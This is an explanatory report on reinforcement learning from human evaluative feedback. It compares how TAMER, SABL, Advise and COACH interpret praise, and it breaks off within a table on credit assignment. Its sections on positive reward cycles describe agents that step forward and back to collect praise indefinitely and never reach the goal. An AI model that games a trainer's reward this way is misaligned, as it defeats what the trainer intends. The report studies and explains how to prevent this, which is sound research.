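# Learning from human evaluative feedback in reinforcement learning: interactive shaping, categorical feedback and policy feedback

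## What evaluative feedback is and three ways to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions to take. Usually a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step, and the agent looks for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. For many tasks that rule is hard to write, and most people who might want to teach a robot cannot program one. Some researchers therefore replace or supplement the rule with a person, the trainer, who watches the agent act and uses a button, a word or a slider to signal how good its behaviour was. This signal, called evaluative feedback, rates what the agent just did but doesn't specify what it should have done instead.

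When a person tells an agent "good", how the agent should change its behaviour depends on what "good" means. It could be an amount of reward, which the agent should learn to predict and seek, as in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, 2009). It could be a discrete message about which action is correct, as in Advise (2013) and SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, 2014). Or it could be a judgement of how the agent currently behaves, as in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, 2017).

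### The decision process, with a dog in a corridor

Researchers model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the numerical reward for that transition. ("Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action.) A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(s,a)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

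An agent that follows its policy collects rewards $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Three more quantities follow from it, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write like this:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

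$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action value $Q$ is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, is positive when the action is better than the policy's average in that state and negative when it is worse.

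Take a virtual dog in a corridor of three cells: start, middle and goal. The dog can step forward or back (at the start, stepping back means bumping into a wall and staying put). The step from the middle into the goal earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. Let $\gamma$ be 2/3, which is low but keeps the fractions short, and let the dog be untrained, so that it goes forward or back with probability 1/2 wherever it is. Then

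$$V(\text{middle}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23\, V(\text{start})$$

$$V(\text{start}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23\, V(\text{middle}) + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23\, V(\text{start})$$

and the solution is 0.6 for the middle and 0.3 for the start. At the start, stepping forward has an action value of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 and stepping back one of 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. In the middle the stakes are higher: the action values are 1 and 0.2, and the advantages +0.4 and −0.4.

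Now suppose the dog has learned to always go forward. The start and stepping forward from it are both worth 0.67, so the advantage of stepping forward is zero. The action is as good as ever, but the dog already takes it every time, so taking it again doesn't improve on the dog's average. Stepping back now has an advantage of −0.22.

### What the trainer has to know and do

People can teach agents in several other ways, and most of them demand more of the person.

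In a demonstration, the person does the task, such as driving a car, moving a robot's arm or playing a game. The agent records which action the person took in each state and learns to imitate it. The person therefore needs the skill to do the task and a way to control the car, robot or game. A trainer who gives evaluative feedback only has to recognise good behaviour. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare this trainer to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments.

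Advice in the everyday sense tells the agent what to do next ("go forward"). The adviser has to know the right action, and a designer has to map the adviser's words to the agent's actions. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) use the word more broadly, for any teaching signal that a person can send without performing the task. Evaluative feedback is therefore one kind of advice. They divide the signals that depend on the current situation into guidance, which is about future actions, and feedback, which is about past ones. Feedback can also be corrective, meaning that it tells the agent after an action what the better action would have been.

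Corrective feedback is easy to confuse with evaluative feedback because two algorithms share the name COACH. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed the corrective one, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, in 2015, and *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds on it. Its trainer also sends +1 or −1, but the sign shifts the action up or down (steer further to the right, for example), so the trainer has to know the direction of the error. From here on, COACH always means the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, where −1 means only that the behaviour was bad.

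The last alternative is the pairwise preference. The agent produces two stretches of behaviour and the person picks the better one. In work by Christiano and colleagues from 2017, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the stretches lasted one to two seconds, and the amount of human feedback could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. The person has to watch two clips instead of one, which costs time and attention, but needs no fixed standard of what counts as good. In return the agent learns which clip was better and gets no direct word on whether either was acceptable. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that comparisons have become so common in the training of language models that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" often just means learning from preferences. They regard this as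 a very narrow slice of the ways in which people can give feedback. (Najar and Chetouani count preferences as a form of evaluative feedback. Keeping the two apart seems more useful, since a "good dog" can stand on its own and a preference cannot.)

Evaluative feedback demands little of the trainer, but it also carries little information. Najar and Chetouani arrange teaching signals on a line from exploration to control, with evaluative feedback next to fully autonomous learning and demonstrations at the control end. The lack of information hardly matters in the corridor, where there are only two actions and the agent can infer the right one from a "bad dog" for the other. With ten actions, a "bad dog" leaves nine candidates, and the agent must try the right one by chance before the trainer can approve it. Trainers seem to feel this limit. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal in 2006, people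 who had only a feedback channel also used it to steer the agent's future actions, which violated the learning algorithm's assumption that feedback referred to past actions.

### One "good dog", three readings

The dog steps from the start to the middle, and the trainer, whose target policy is "always go forward", says "good dog". Trainers don't calculate returns before speaking, but an algorithm has to assume something about what the praise represents, and in the corridor there are already four possibilities for this step.

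| What "good dog" might measure | Untrained dog | Dog that always goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward for the step | 0 | 0 |
| Action value under the target policy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Advantage over the dog's current policy | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correctness signal (1 if the action matches the target policy, else 0) | 1 | 1 |

A trainer who only relayed the task reward would stay silent here, at the step where the untrained dog most needs help. Under all the other candidates, the trainer would praise the untrained dog. They differ on whether the trainer would keep praising the dog once it has mastered the corridor.

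The first reading is interactive shaping, used by TAMER, in which praise changes behaviour only through the agent's predictions of feedback. The agent treats "good dog" as a number, say +1, and as an example of the feedback for stepping forward in the start cell. It raises its prediction for that state and action. The next time it is in the start cell, it compares its predictions for forward and back and takes the action with the higher one.

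Under the second reading, categorical feedback, the "good dog" has no numeric size. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, which introduced this approach, treats feedback as discrete communication that depends on the behaviour the trainer wants and the trainer's strategy for using praise, punishment and silence. The agent compares how likely the praise would be if the trainer wanted the dog to go forward with how likely it would be if the trainer wanted it to go back. Praise is far more likely in the first case, so the agent raises its probability that forward is the correct action, by an amount that depends on the trainer's habits. The agent can learn from silence in the same way. If a trainer praises every good step, silence suggests that the step was wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete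 feedback*, criticise earlier algorithms for treating feedback as a numeric reward and for assuming that all trainers give it in the same way.

The third reading, policy feedback, has two versions. In Advise, the agent treats the "good dog" as a label marking "forward at the start" as the right action, and uses its tally of such labels to make choosing that action more likely. In COACH, the agent takes the "good dog" to mean "better than what you usually do here" and adjusts its current policy to make forward somewhat more probable. It keeps no tally or model of the trainer, and its policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback.

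The format of the signal does not determine which reading is correct, since a designer can feed the same button press to any of the four algorithms. Najar and Chetouani list feedback given as a number between −1 and 1, as either −1 or 1, as words of praise only, and as "correct" or "wrong", collected through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity.

### Source of reward or teacher of actions

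The three readings depend on a choice between two views of the trainer. The first treats the trainer as a source of reward, which the agent tries to maximise over time. The second treats the trainer as a teacher with a target policy in mind, and every signal as evidence about that policy. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, if the feedback is stationary (the same behaviour always earns the same signal) and the trainer means the agent to maximise it, the agent can treat it as a reward function and run any standard algorithm. A few early systems did this with some success, including an agent that learned from several users of an online chat room. MacGlashan and colleagues favour the second view and take feedback to be closer to a comment on the agent's behaviour.

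SABL and Advise treat the person as a teacher, since both infer which actions the person considers correct. COACH also does, but its trainer's feedback conveys a direction of improvement relative to the agent's current policy.

TAMER is harder to place. As in the first picture, feedback is numeric, and the agent learns to predict it and picks the action with the highest prediction. But TAMER is myopic, because it sets the discount factor to 0 and considers only the feedback it expects for the very next action. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the formula for $Q$ removes everything after the immediate reward, so the action value equals the immediate reward. With the task reward alone, a myopic dog in the corridor could not tell which way to go, because both actions at the start give a reward of 0. It can learn from a trainer because the trainer has already looked ahead and praises the step towards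 the goal before the dog reaches any reward. For that reason MacGlashan and colleagues allow that the numbers TAMER learns from may be samples of the optimal action values instead of rewards. On this view, the feedback is a teacher's judgment of the action, expressed as a number.

### Rival classifications

This report uses the three families from a 2020 review of interactive reinforcement learning by Lin and colleagues, which groups algorithms by whether they interpret the human's signal as numeric reward, categorical feedback or policy feedback. Other surveys use different criteria, so the same algorithm can appear in different categories.

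How to interpret evaluative feedback is unsettled, and two surveys by largely the same people classify the same methods differently. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) say that Advise treats feedback as direct policy labels and that TAMER treats it as a reward function. The 2021 survey, by three of the same authors and a new colleague, equates feedback with either reward or value. Feedback is "reward" if it rates the current decision immediately and "value" if it rates the decision in light of a forecast of future behaviour. This survey lists Advise under reward, and TAMER and COACH under value.

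The move makes sense for TAMER, because reward and value coincide for a myopic agent, but it is hard to defend for Advise. Both surveys give the same formula for Advise, which computes the probability that an action is good from the counts of "right" and "wrong" labels. The formula contains no reward to accumulate. The forecast criterion does not support the move either. Stepping forward from the start is "right" only because the goal lies beyond the middle, so the label already contains a forecast.

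Najar and Chetouani sort methods by where the human signal enters learning, which can be the reward function, the value function, the policy or the final decision. COACH, Advise and SABL all use the signal to shape the policy. A learned model of feedback like TAMER's can fit several of these categories. If there is also a task reward, a designer can add the model's predictions to that reward, to the action values, or only to the comparison the agent makes when it chooses an action.

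Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, similarly classify methods by the component of the algorithm that the feedback alters. They list COACH under policy and its deep-network version under reward function. This is odd because *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the paper on the deep version, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, just as the original does.

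The most recent scheme, in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), sorts methods by what they do to the task reward. A method may add a term to it, replace it, redistribute it over time or relabel it, or leave it unchanged and influence learning in another way. TAMER counts as replacement, while Advise and COACH fall into the last class, called "reward-adjacent" guidance. The scheme is meant to show where a well-known theorem applies. The theorem guarantees that certain added terms leave the best policy unchanged, but it covers only added terms, so it does not apply directly to any of these three methods. That is a useful warning, but TAMER and COACH seem less different than the scheme suggests. COACH in its original form has no task reward to leave unchanged, and its trainer stands in for the reward function as fully as TAMER's does.

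| Scheme | What it sorts by | TAMER | SABL | Advise | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2020 | Meaning of the signal | Numeric reward | Categorical | Policy feedback | Policy feedback |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Interpretation of the signal | Reward function | not placed | Policy labels | Advantage |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Matching quantity in reinforcement learning | Value | not placed | Reward | Value |
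| Najar and Chetouani | Stage at which the signal enters | Reward, value or policy | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| Bahrpeyma | Effect on the task reward | Replacement | not placed | Guidance | Guidance |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | Whether feedback depends on current behaviour | Independent | Independent | Independent | Dependent |

The three-way division does not separate SABL and Advise cleanly. MacGlashan and colleagues describe both as treating feedback as discrete, probabilistic evidence about a policy. SABL adds parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Mathematically, Advise is closer to SABL than to COACH, although Advise and COACH share the label "policy feedback".

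In the last row of the table, MacGlashan and colleagues sort by an assumption about people, which is whether a trainer's response to an action changes with how the agent has been behaving. Most of the other schemes describe what an algorithm does with a signal. An experiment can test the assumption by showing trainers two dogs that take the same action, one that used to do worse and one that used to do better, and checking whether the trainers praise both.

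## Why human praise fails as an ordinary reward

The simplest way to use a trainer's signal is to treat it as ordinary reward, without asking what the trainer means by it. A designer takes a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and replaces its reward function with the trainer's button presses, scoring "good dog" as +1, "bad dog" as −1 and silence as 0. This requires no new algorithm, and several early systems and some later deep agents have used it.

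Take Q-learning, one of the best-known standard algorithms. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the action value for every state and action. After each step it receives feedback $f$, finds itself in a new state $s'$ and updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the new evidence (the feedback plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old estimate.

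The dog starts again in its corridor with all estimates at 0, a learning rate of 1/2 and a discount of 0.95, which is more typical than the 2/3 used earlier. The trainer praises every step towards the goal and says nothing when the dog steps back. The dog steps from the start to the middle, is praised, and its estimate for that step rises to 0.5. Then it steps back. The estimate for stepping back also rises, to 1/2 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24, because the dog is now where it can earn praise again. Q-learning credits an action with the rewards that become available after it, which is what a designer wants when the reward is a game score, but here it gives value to a step the trainer never approved of.

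### A loop that pays better than the goal

With enough practice the estimates settle. A dog that goes straight to the goal hears praise twice, for a return of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and then the episode ends and the praise with it. A dog that steps forward and back for ever hears praise on every second step:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.9025} \approx 10.26$$

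In the middle cell, stepping into the goal is worth 1 and stepping back is worth 0.95 × 10.26 ≈ 9.74. So a dog that maximises praise never enters the goal, even though the trainer has made no mistakes. A sequence like this that returns the agent to where it began with a net gain is called a positive reward cycle.

The loop has a higher return than the goal whenever $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ is larger than $1+\gamma$. This simplifies to $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 1$, which holds for any discount factor above about 0.618. Even at a discount factor of 2/3, the loop's return is 1.8, compared with 1.67 for the goal.

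The trainer can break the loop by punishing the step back. If that step earns −1, looping returns $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^2) = 1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.51 at a discount of 0.95, which is less than the return from reaching the goal. At this discount, the punishment has to be more than 0.85 times the size of the praise, and as the discount approaches 1, the required punishment approaches the full size of the praise. A larger reward at the goal would also work, but it would have to exceed 9.74, almost ten times the praise for an ordinary good step.

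| Feedback at a discount of 0.95 | Straight to the goal | Forward and back for ever | Better for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step forward, silence for a step back | 1.95 | 10.26 | Loop |
| +1 forward, −0.5 back | 1.95 | 5.38 | Loop |
| +1 forward, −1 back | 1.95 | 0.51 | Goal |
| +1 only for entering the goal | 0.95 | 0 | Goal |
| Silence forward, −1 back | 0 | −9.74 | Goal |

Punishment for undoing progress has to cancel the praise for making it. If a trainer praises generously and scolds sparingly, the agent can accumulate reward by repeatedly making and undoing the same progress. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, identified this problem, which they called "positive circuits", and traced it to a bias they had observed in people towards giving positive reward.

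### Two early systems

Not every system of this kind fails. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that joined LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, as a user. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a "roll call" (a local word game in which people sign up to a statement) or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with explicit commands, and it also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions.

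Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over those five months. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users grew tired of things they had liked at first, and satisfied users stopped responding because they saw no need to keep rewarding a program that already behaved as they wished. For example, two of the most dedicated trainers, User M and User S, gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. User M gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M with a probability of 0.99. User S gave feedback 69 times, and Cobot learned to choose comments on the mood in the room with a probability of 0.38, against 0.11 by chance.

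So Cobot did learn from people who trained it in earnest, but most users did not train it that way. Of the 254, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority of users Cobot's choices stayed close to random. But the falling reward is a problem for anyone who treats feedback as a reward. An algorithm that counts silence as 0 treats contented and indifferent users alike, and it gets less reward the better it serves its users. Positive reward cycles probably had little chance to form here, since Cobot's actions were mostly separate remarks and for most users the learned preferences hardly depended on the situation.

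*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to a simulated prosthetic arm. The controller used electrical signals from a volunteer's arm muscles to set the speed of the elbow and wrist every 5 milliseconds. The trainer saw the arm's position overlaid on the target position and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of training, the arm kept to its targets most of the time, both on the muscle recording used in training and on one from a different day.

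This controller draws each joint speed from a bell curve and learns both the centre and the width. When feedback departs from what the controller has learned to predict, the curve widens and the arm tries more varied movements. Pilarski and colleagues see this as a strength, because the arm can adapt when the user's wishes change. They also warn that a trainer who is inconsistent for long may degrade a good policy in the same way, though they did not test this. The curve also widens when a trainer simply stops rewarding a behaviour, as Cobot's satisfied users did. Switching learning off after training is one solution, but Pilarski and colleagues would prefer a method that keeps the reward steady while the user is inactive.

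Two features of the task may have kept the arm from getting stuck in loops. The task had no goal state that would end the praise, so the arm could keep receiving it by holding the right posture. The discount factor of 0.99 also applied every 5 milliseconds, which reduced feedback one second away to about 13% of its value.

### Praise as guidance and encouragement

Both systems were designed on the assumption that people use the reward channel as the algorithm requires. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal examined that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using a video game in which 18 people taught a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used ordinary Q-learning with a discount of 0.75, in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. People dragged the mouse to send a message between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to direct the message at it. The instructions described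 these messages as feedback. The learning algorithm ignored the clicks, which were used only to record what people meant.

When Sophie faces the shelf and the bowl and tray on it are empty, praise for the bowl can only mean "use the bowl next", because an empty bowl on the shelf is not the result of any useful step. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave praise of this kind. Q-learning credits it to Sophie's last action, which may have been turning to the shelf or putting the eggs back on it.

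People also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of a participant's signals were positive. Most participants leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement can't explain the imbalance. Several participants said they believed she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also consider that people may feel bad about punishing, or may give up on punishment when it has no visible effect. Whatever the cause, this excess of praise is what lets an agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

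Unlike Cobot's users, these trainers gave feedback at an increasing rate over the first three quarters of training, as they noticed that it worked. They averaged 0.77 signals per action. Much of the difference may be because they trained Sophie in a single session and their pay depended on Sophie's performance, whereas Cobot's users gave feedback in a chat room over five months.

Seventeen of the 18 trainers taught Sophie the task. A standard algorithm can evidently learn despite much misdirected praise, at least from trainers who respond to most of its actions.

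### Incentive or message

People might expect a learner to treat their praise as a reward or as a message. According to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), psychologists have often assumed that rewards and punishments from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as good and bad outcomes from the environment. If teachers share that assumption, they are setting up incentives and should avoid rewarding the wrong behavior. They may instead mean praise as a message that an action was correct. A learner that takes it this way has no reason to walk in circles, because hearing "correct" again for the same step gains it nothing.

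Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to tell the two apart. A virtual dog stands on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It should walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying off the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

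No participant saw a whole walk, but the researchers could add up the responses along any route. One route goes up twice and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. A dog earned an average of +1.20 for this route, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Only one participant's pattern of feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

Perhaps these people assumed that dogs don't look ahead, which would make the loop harmless. But when the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so most people thought dogs care about later rewards. A dog could like that package without planning a six-step detour to get it, though, so the answer doesn't fully rule out the assumption.

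The responses fell mainly into two patterns, with 17 people in each. One group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message account predicts. The other praised any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. The second pattern is worse for a learner that maximises reward, because the dog can walk back and forth on the path and be praised at every step. This pattern also doesn't fit the idea that praise simply means "correct". Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching an intermediate lesson, "stay on the path", before the full task.

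A second experiment used a single dog over eight "game days". The 37 participants believed they were training it, but its behavior was scripted. It improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The loop still received +0.67 on average, and its feedback was positive for 24 of the 37 participants.

In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported these experiments again together with several new ones. One ruled out the labels on the scale as an explanation. Forty people had only physical rewards and punishments to give (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and forty had only words, and 36 and 35 of them respectively produced a positive reward cycle. Another gave the scripted dog seven perfect days before it walked the loop. By then the loop's total had fallen to 0.19, which is statistically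 indistinguishable from zero, though people still praised the correct steps within it. Praise therefore fades as the dog improves but does not vanish. That is a problem for the simple message account, because a correct step stays correct however often the dog has taken it. (MacGlashan and colleagues had already tested directly, in 2017, whether feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving.)

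The dogs in the earlier experiments did not learn, so no trainer had seen praise backfire. Three further experiments, with 180 people each, used dogs that did learn. Some participants taught one of four algorithms that maximise reward, and others taught one of two that treat feedback as evidence about the target policy. Over ten game days, all the dogs learned to stay on the path. People who taught the second type could also get the dog into the house, while the reward-maximising dogs typically stayed outside and kept collecting praise.

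The trainers could see this happening and could have cut the praise for intermediate steps, but they cut it no more than the people whose dogs were doing well. In the first of the three experiments, learners that planned ahead with a map of the grid were harder to teach than those that relied on trial and error, because better planners are better at exploiting loops. Teaching failed in the same way when the dog made no random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

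People on the receiving end of feedback also seem to see it as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

The loops are weaker evidence about what teachers intend than about how algorithms handle their feedback. A teacher could mean praise as an incentive and fail to foresee the loop, and ten game days on a nine-tile grid may be too few to work out what went wrong. Either way, a designer has to deal with feedback that misleads a reward-maximising learner and that people don't reliably correct when the learner goes astray.

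### When ordinary reward learning works

Consistent signals surely help ordinary reward learning, but they aren't sufficient. The prosthetic arm supports the usual reply that they are, but the trainer in the corridor is perfectly consistent and the dog still never arrives. The feedback must also contain no loop that earns more reward than completing the task. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainer must therefore watch for exploits, which limits how they can teach.

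A trainer who knows about the problem can meet that condition. Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for walking backwards or entering the garden. All six algorithms learned the task from them, including the four that human trainers had failed to teach. But this approach requires the trainer to withhold praise until the agent first reaches the goal, even for a good first step. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. If the corridor episode lasts at most six steps and the dog doesn't discount future rewards, it can step back twice on the way and enter the goal on the last step, earning four praises instead of two.

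A designer can also change the task so that reaching the goal doesn't end the praise. Suppose someone puts the dog back at the start as soon as it reaches the goal, and the dog treats this as part of one endless task. Going forward now earns praise at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, against 10.26 for the loop. Knox and Stone (2015) tried this remedy with human trainers in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*. In simple tasks, it reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and their agent learned successfully while giving weight to future feedback. That agent updated its estimates for all states together. With more complex problems in mind, Knox and Stone also tested updates that favoured states close to the agent's current position, and the surplus of praise caused trouble again even in continuing tasks.

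The remaining option is to lower the discount factor. Knox and Stone concluded in 2012 that tasks which end at a goal require heavy discounting of human reward. In the corridor, any discount factor below 0.618 is low enough. At 0, which TAMER uses, the dog in the middle cell compares only the immediate praise for stepping forward with the silence for stepping back, and walks into the goal.

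## Interactive shaping: predicting the trainer's feedback with TAMER

At a discount factor of 0, the Q-learning update loses its term for the next state. What remains is

$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[h - \hat H(s,a)\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the trainer's signal. The estimate needs a new name, $\hat H$, because it no longer stands for a sum of future rewards. It predicts the feedback for action $a$ in state $s$. Without the hat, $H$ stands for the feedback the trainer would really give, which the agent has to infer from examples. Fitting a function to examples is supervised learning, a simpler problem than reinforcement learning.

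Predicting the trainer's feedback is the core of TAMER. Knox and Stone introduced the method in *TAMER* (2008) with an agent that played Tetris. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) extended it to tasks in which actions follow each other too fast for a trainer to judge them one at a time. Knox and Stone took the word "shaping" from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. Reward shaping is a different method that adds a term to the task reward, whereas a TAMER agent in its basic form never sees a task reward.

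### One step of the algorithm

At each time step, the agent

1. adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step, +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative, to get $h$;
2. works out which recent action the presses refer to;
3. compares $h$ with the model's prediction for that action and corrects the model, or leaves it alone if $h$ is 0;
4. predicts the feedback for every action available in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

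In the corridor, the model can be a table with one entry for each state and action. Tetris has more than $2^{200}$ possible boards, so the agent needs a model that carries over from boards it has seen to boards it hasn't. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The squared error on one example is $\tfrac12\,[h - w\cdot\phi(s,a)]^2$, and a small step in the direction that reduces it changes the weights by

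$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl[h - w\cdot\phi(s,a)\bigr]\,\phi(s,a)$$

The features described a board by the heights of its columns, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). They described a placement by how it changed these numbers. Suppose the model has only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, with both weights at 0 and a step size of 0.01. The agent places a piece that adds two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses the negative key, which gives feedback of −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the weights become −0.02 per hole and −0.01 per row. If the next piece can either make one hole or add one row, the agent predicts −0.02 for the hole and −0.01 for the row, so it adds the row.

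Both predictions are tiny next to the −1 the trainer might really give, and in a short session they may never get close to it. The agent can still choose correctly, because it only needs to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would:

$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

Not updating the model when $h$ is 0 avoids the problem that Cobot had with contented users. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped because the agent already behaves well, so they treated silence as uninformative. In their later grid-world experiments, however, they updated the model at every step, so silence counted as a 0.

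The dog's first two steps in the corridor show the difference from ordinary Q-learning. It steps forward, hears praise, and its prediction for that step rises to 0.5. Then it steps back and hears nothing. TAMER leaves the estimate for stepping back at 0, whereas Q-learning raised it to 0.24 because the dog could then earn praise again.

Knox and Stone found that the agent explored enough in their tasks even though it always took the action with the highest predicted feedback. A trainer who dislikes an action punishes it until its prediction drops below that of an alternative, which the agent then tries. Exploration therefore depends on the trainer's knowledge. If the trainer is content with a mediocre action and doesn't know that a better one exists, the agent may never try the better one.

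### Why a short-sighted agent can act well

TAMER can choose actions without considering their future consequences because the trainer is supposed to have considered them already. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, describe feedback as a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of recent behaviour. A game score, by contrast, may arrive hundreds of actions after the decision that earned it. Working out which action deserves the credit is a large part of what makes reinforcement learning hard, and an attentive trainer does this for the agent.

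On this account, $H$ serves as an action value. Suppose the trainer in the corridor reported optimal action values, with the earlier discount of 2/3. At the start, stepping forward would get 0.67 and stepping back 0.44. In the middle, stepping forward would get 1 and stepping back 0.44. A dog that always chooses the action with the higher value would go straight to the goal.

A dog that treats the same numbers as rewards and plans ahead does worse, because it values stepping forward and back for ever at 1.73 and going straight to the goal at only 0.67 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.33. Each number already includes the future, so adding up later numbers counts the future twice. Acting myopically is convenient for the programmer, and it is also the correct way to use feedback that resembles an action value.

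The drawback is that the trainer has to indicate what is right in every kind of situation. A designer can specify a goal with a one-line reward function, such as −1 for every step until the agent arrives, and let the agent find a route. A myopic agent can't learn from that reward because every action gets the same −1. It needs approval or disapproval at each junction, or at least at junctions similar enough for the model to generalise from.

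### Which action did the trainer mean?

A person needs time to see an action, judge it and press a key. This delay caused little difficulty in Tetris, because each placement took more than a second. The agent treated any feedback given while a piece was falling as a judgment of the previous piece's placement. At worst, it repeated a bad placement once before the punishment updated its model.

In other tasks, the agent keeps acting before the trainer can respond. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a car sits in a valley between two hills, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken several more by the time the trainer reacted to one.

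Knox and Stone treat the delay as random, with a probability density $p(x)$ over the number of seconds $x$ between an event and the key press. If a time step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

The credits add up to 1. For mountain car, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that people cannot respond in less than 0.2 seconds. The robot study used 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and a later grid world 0.15 to 0.4. The width of this window matters most when time steps are short, as in this example with steps of 0.15 seconds and a key press that arrives exactly at the end of a step:

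| Time before the key press | Credit if delay is 0.2–0.8 s | Credit if delay is 0.2–0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.25 | 0.375 |
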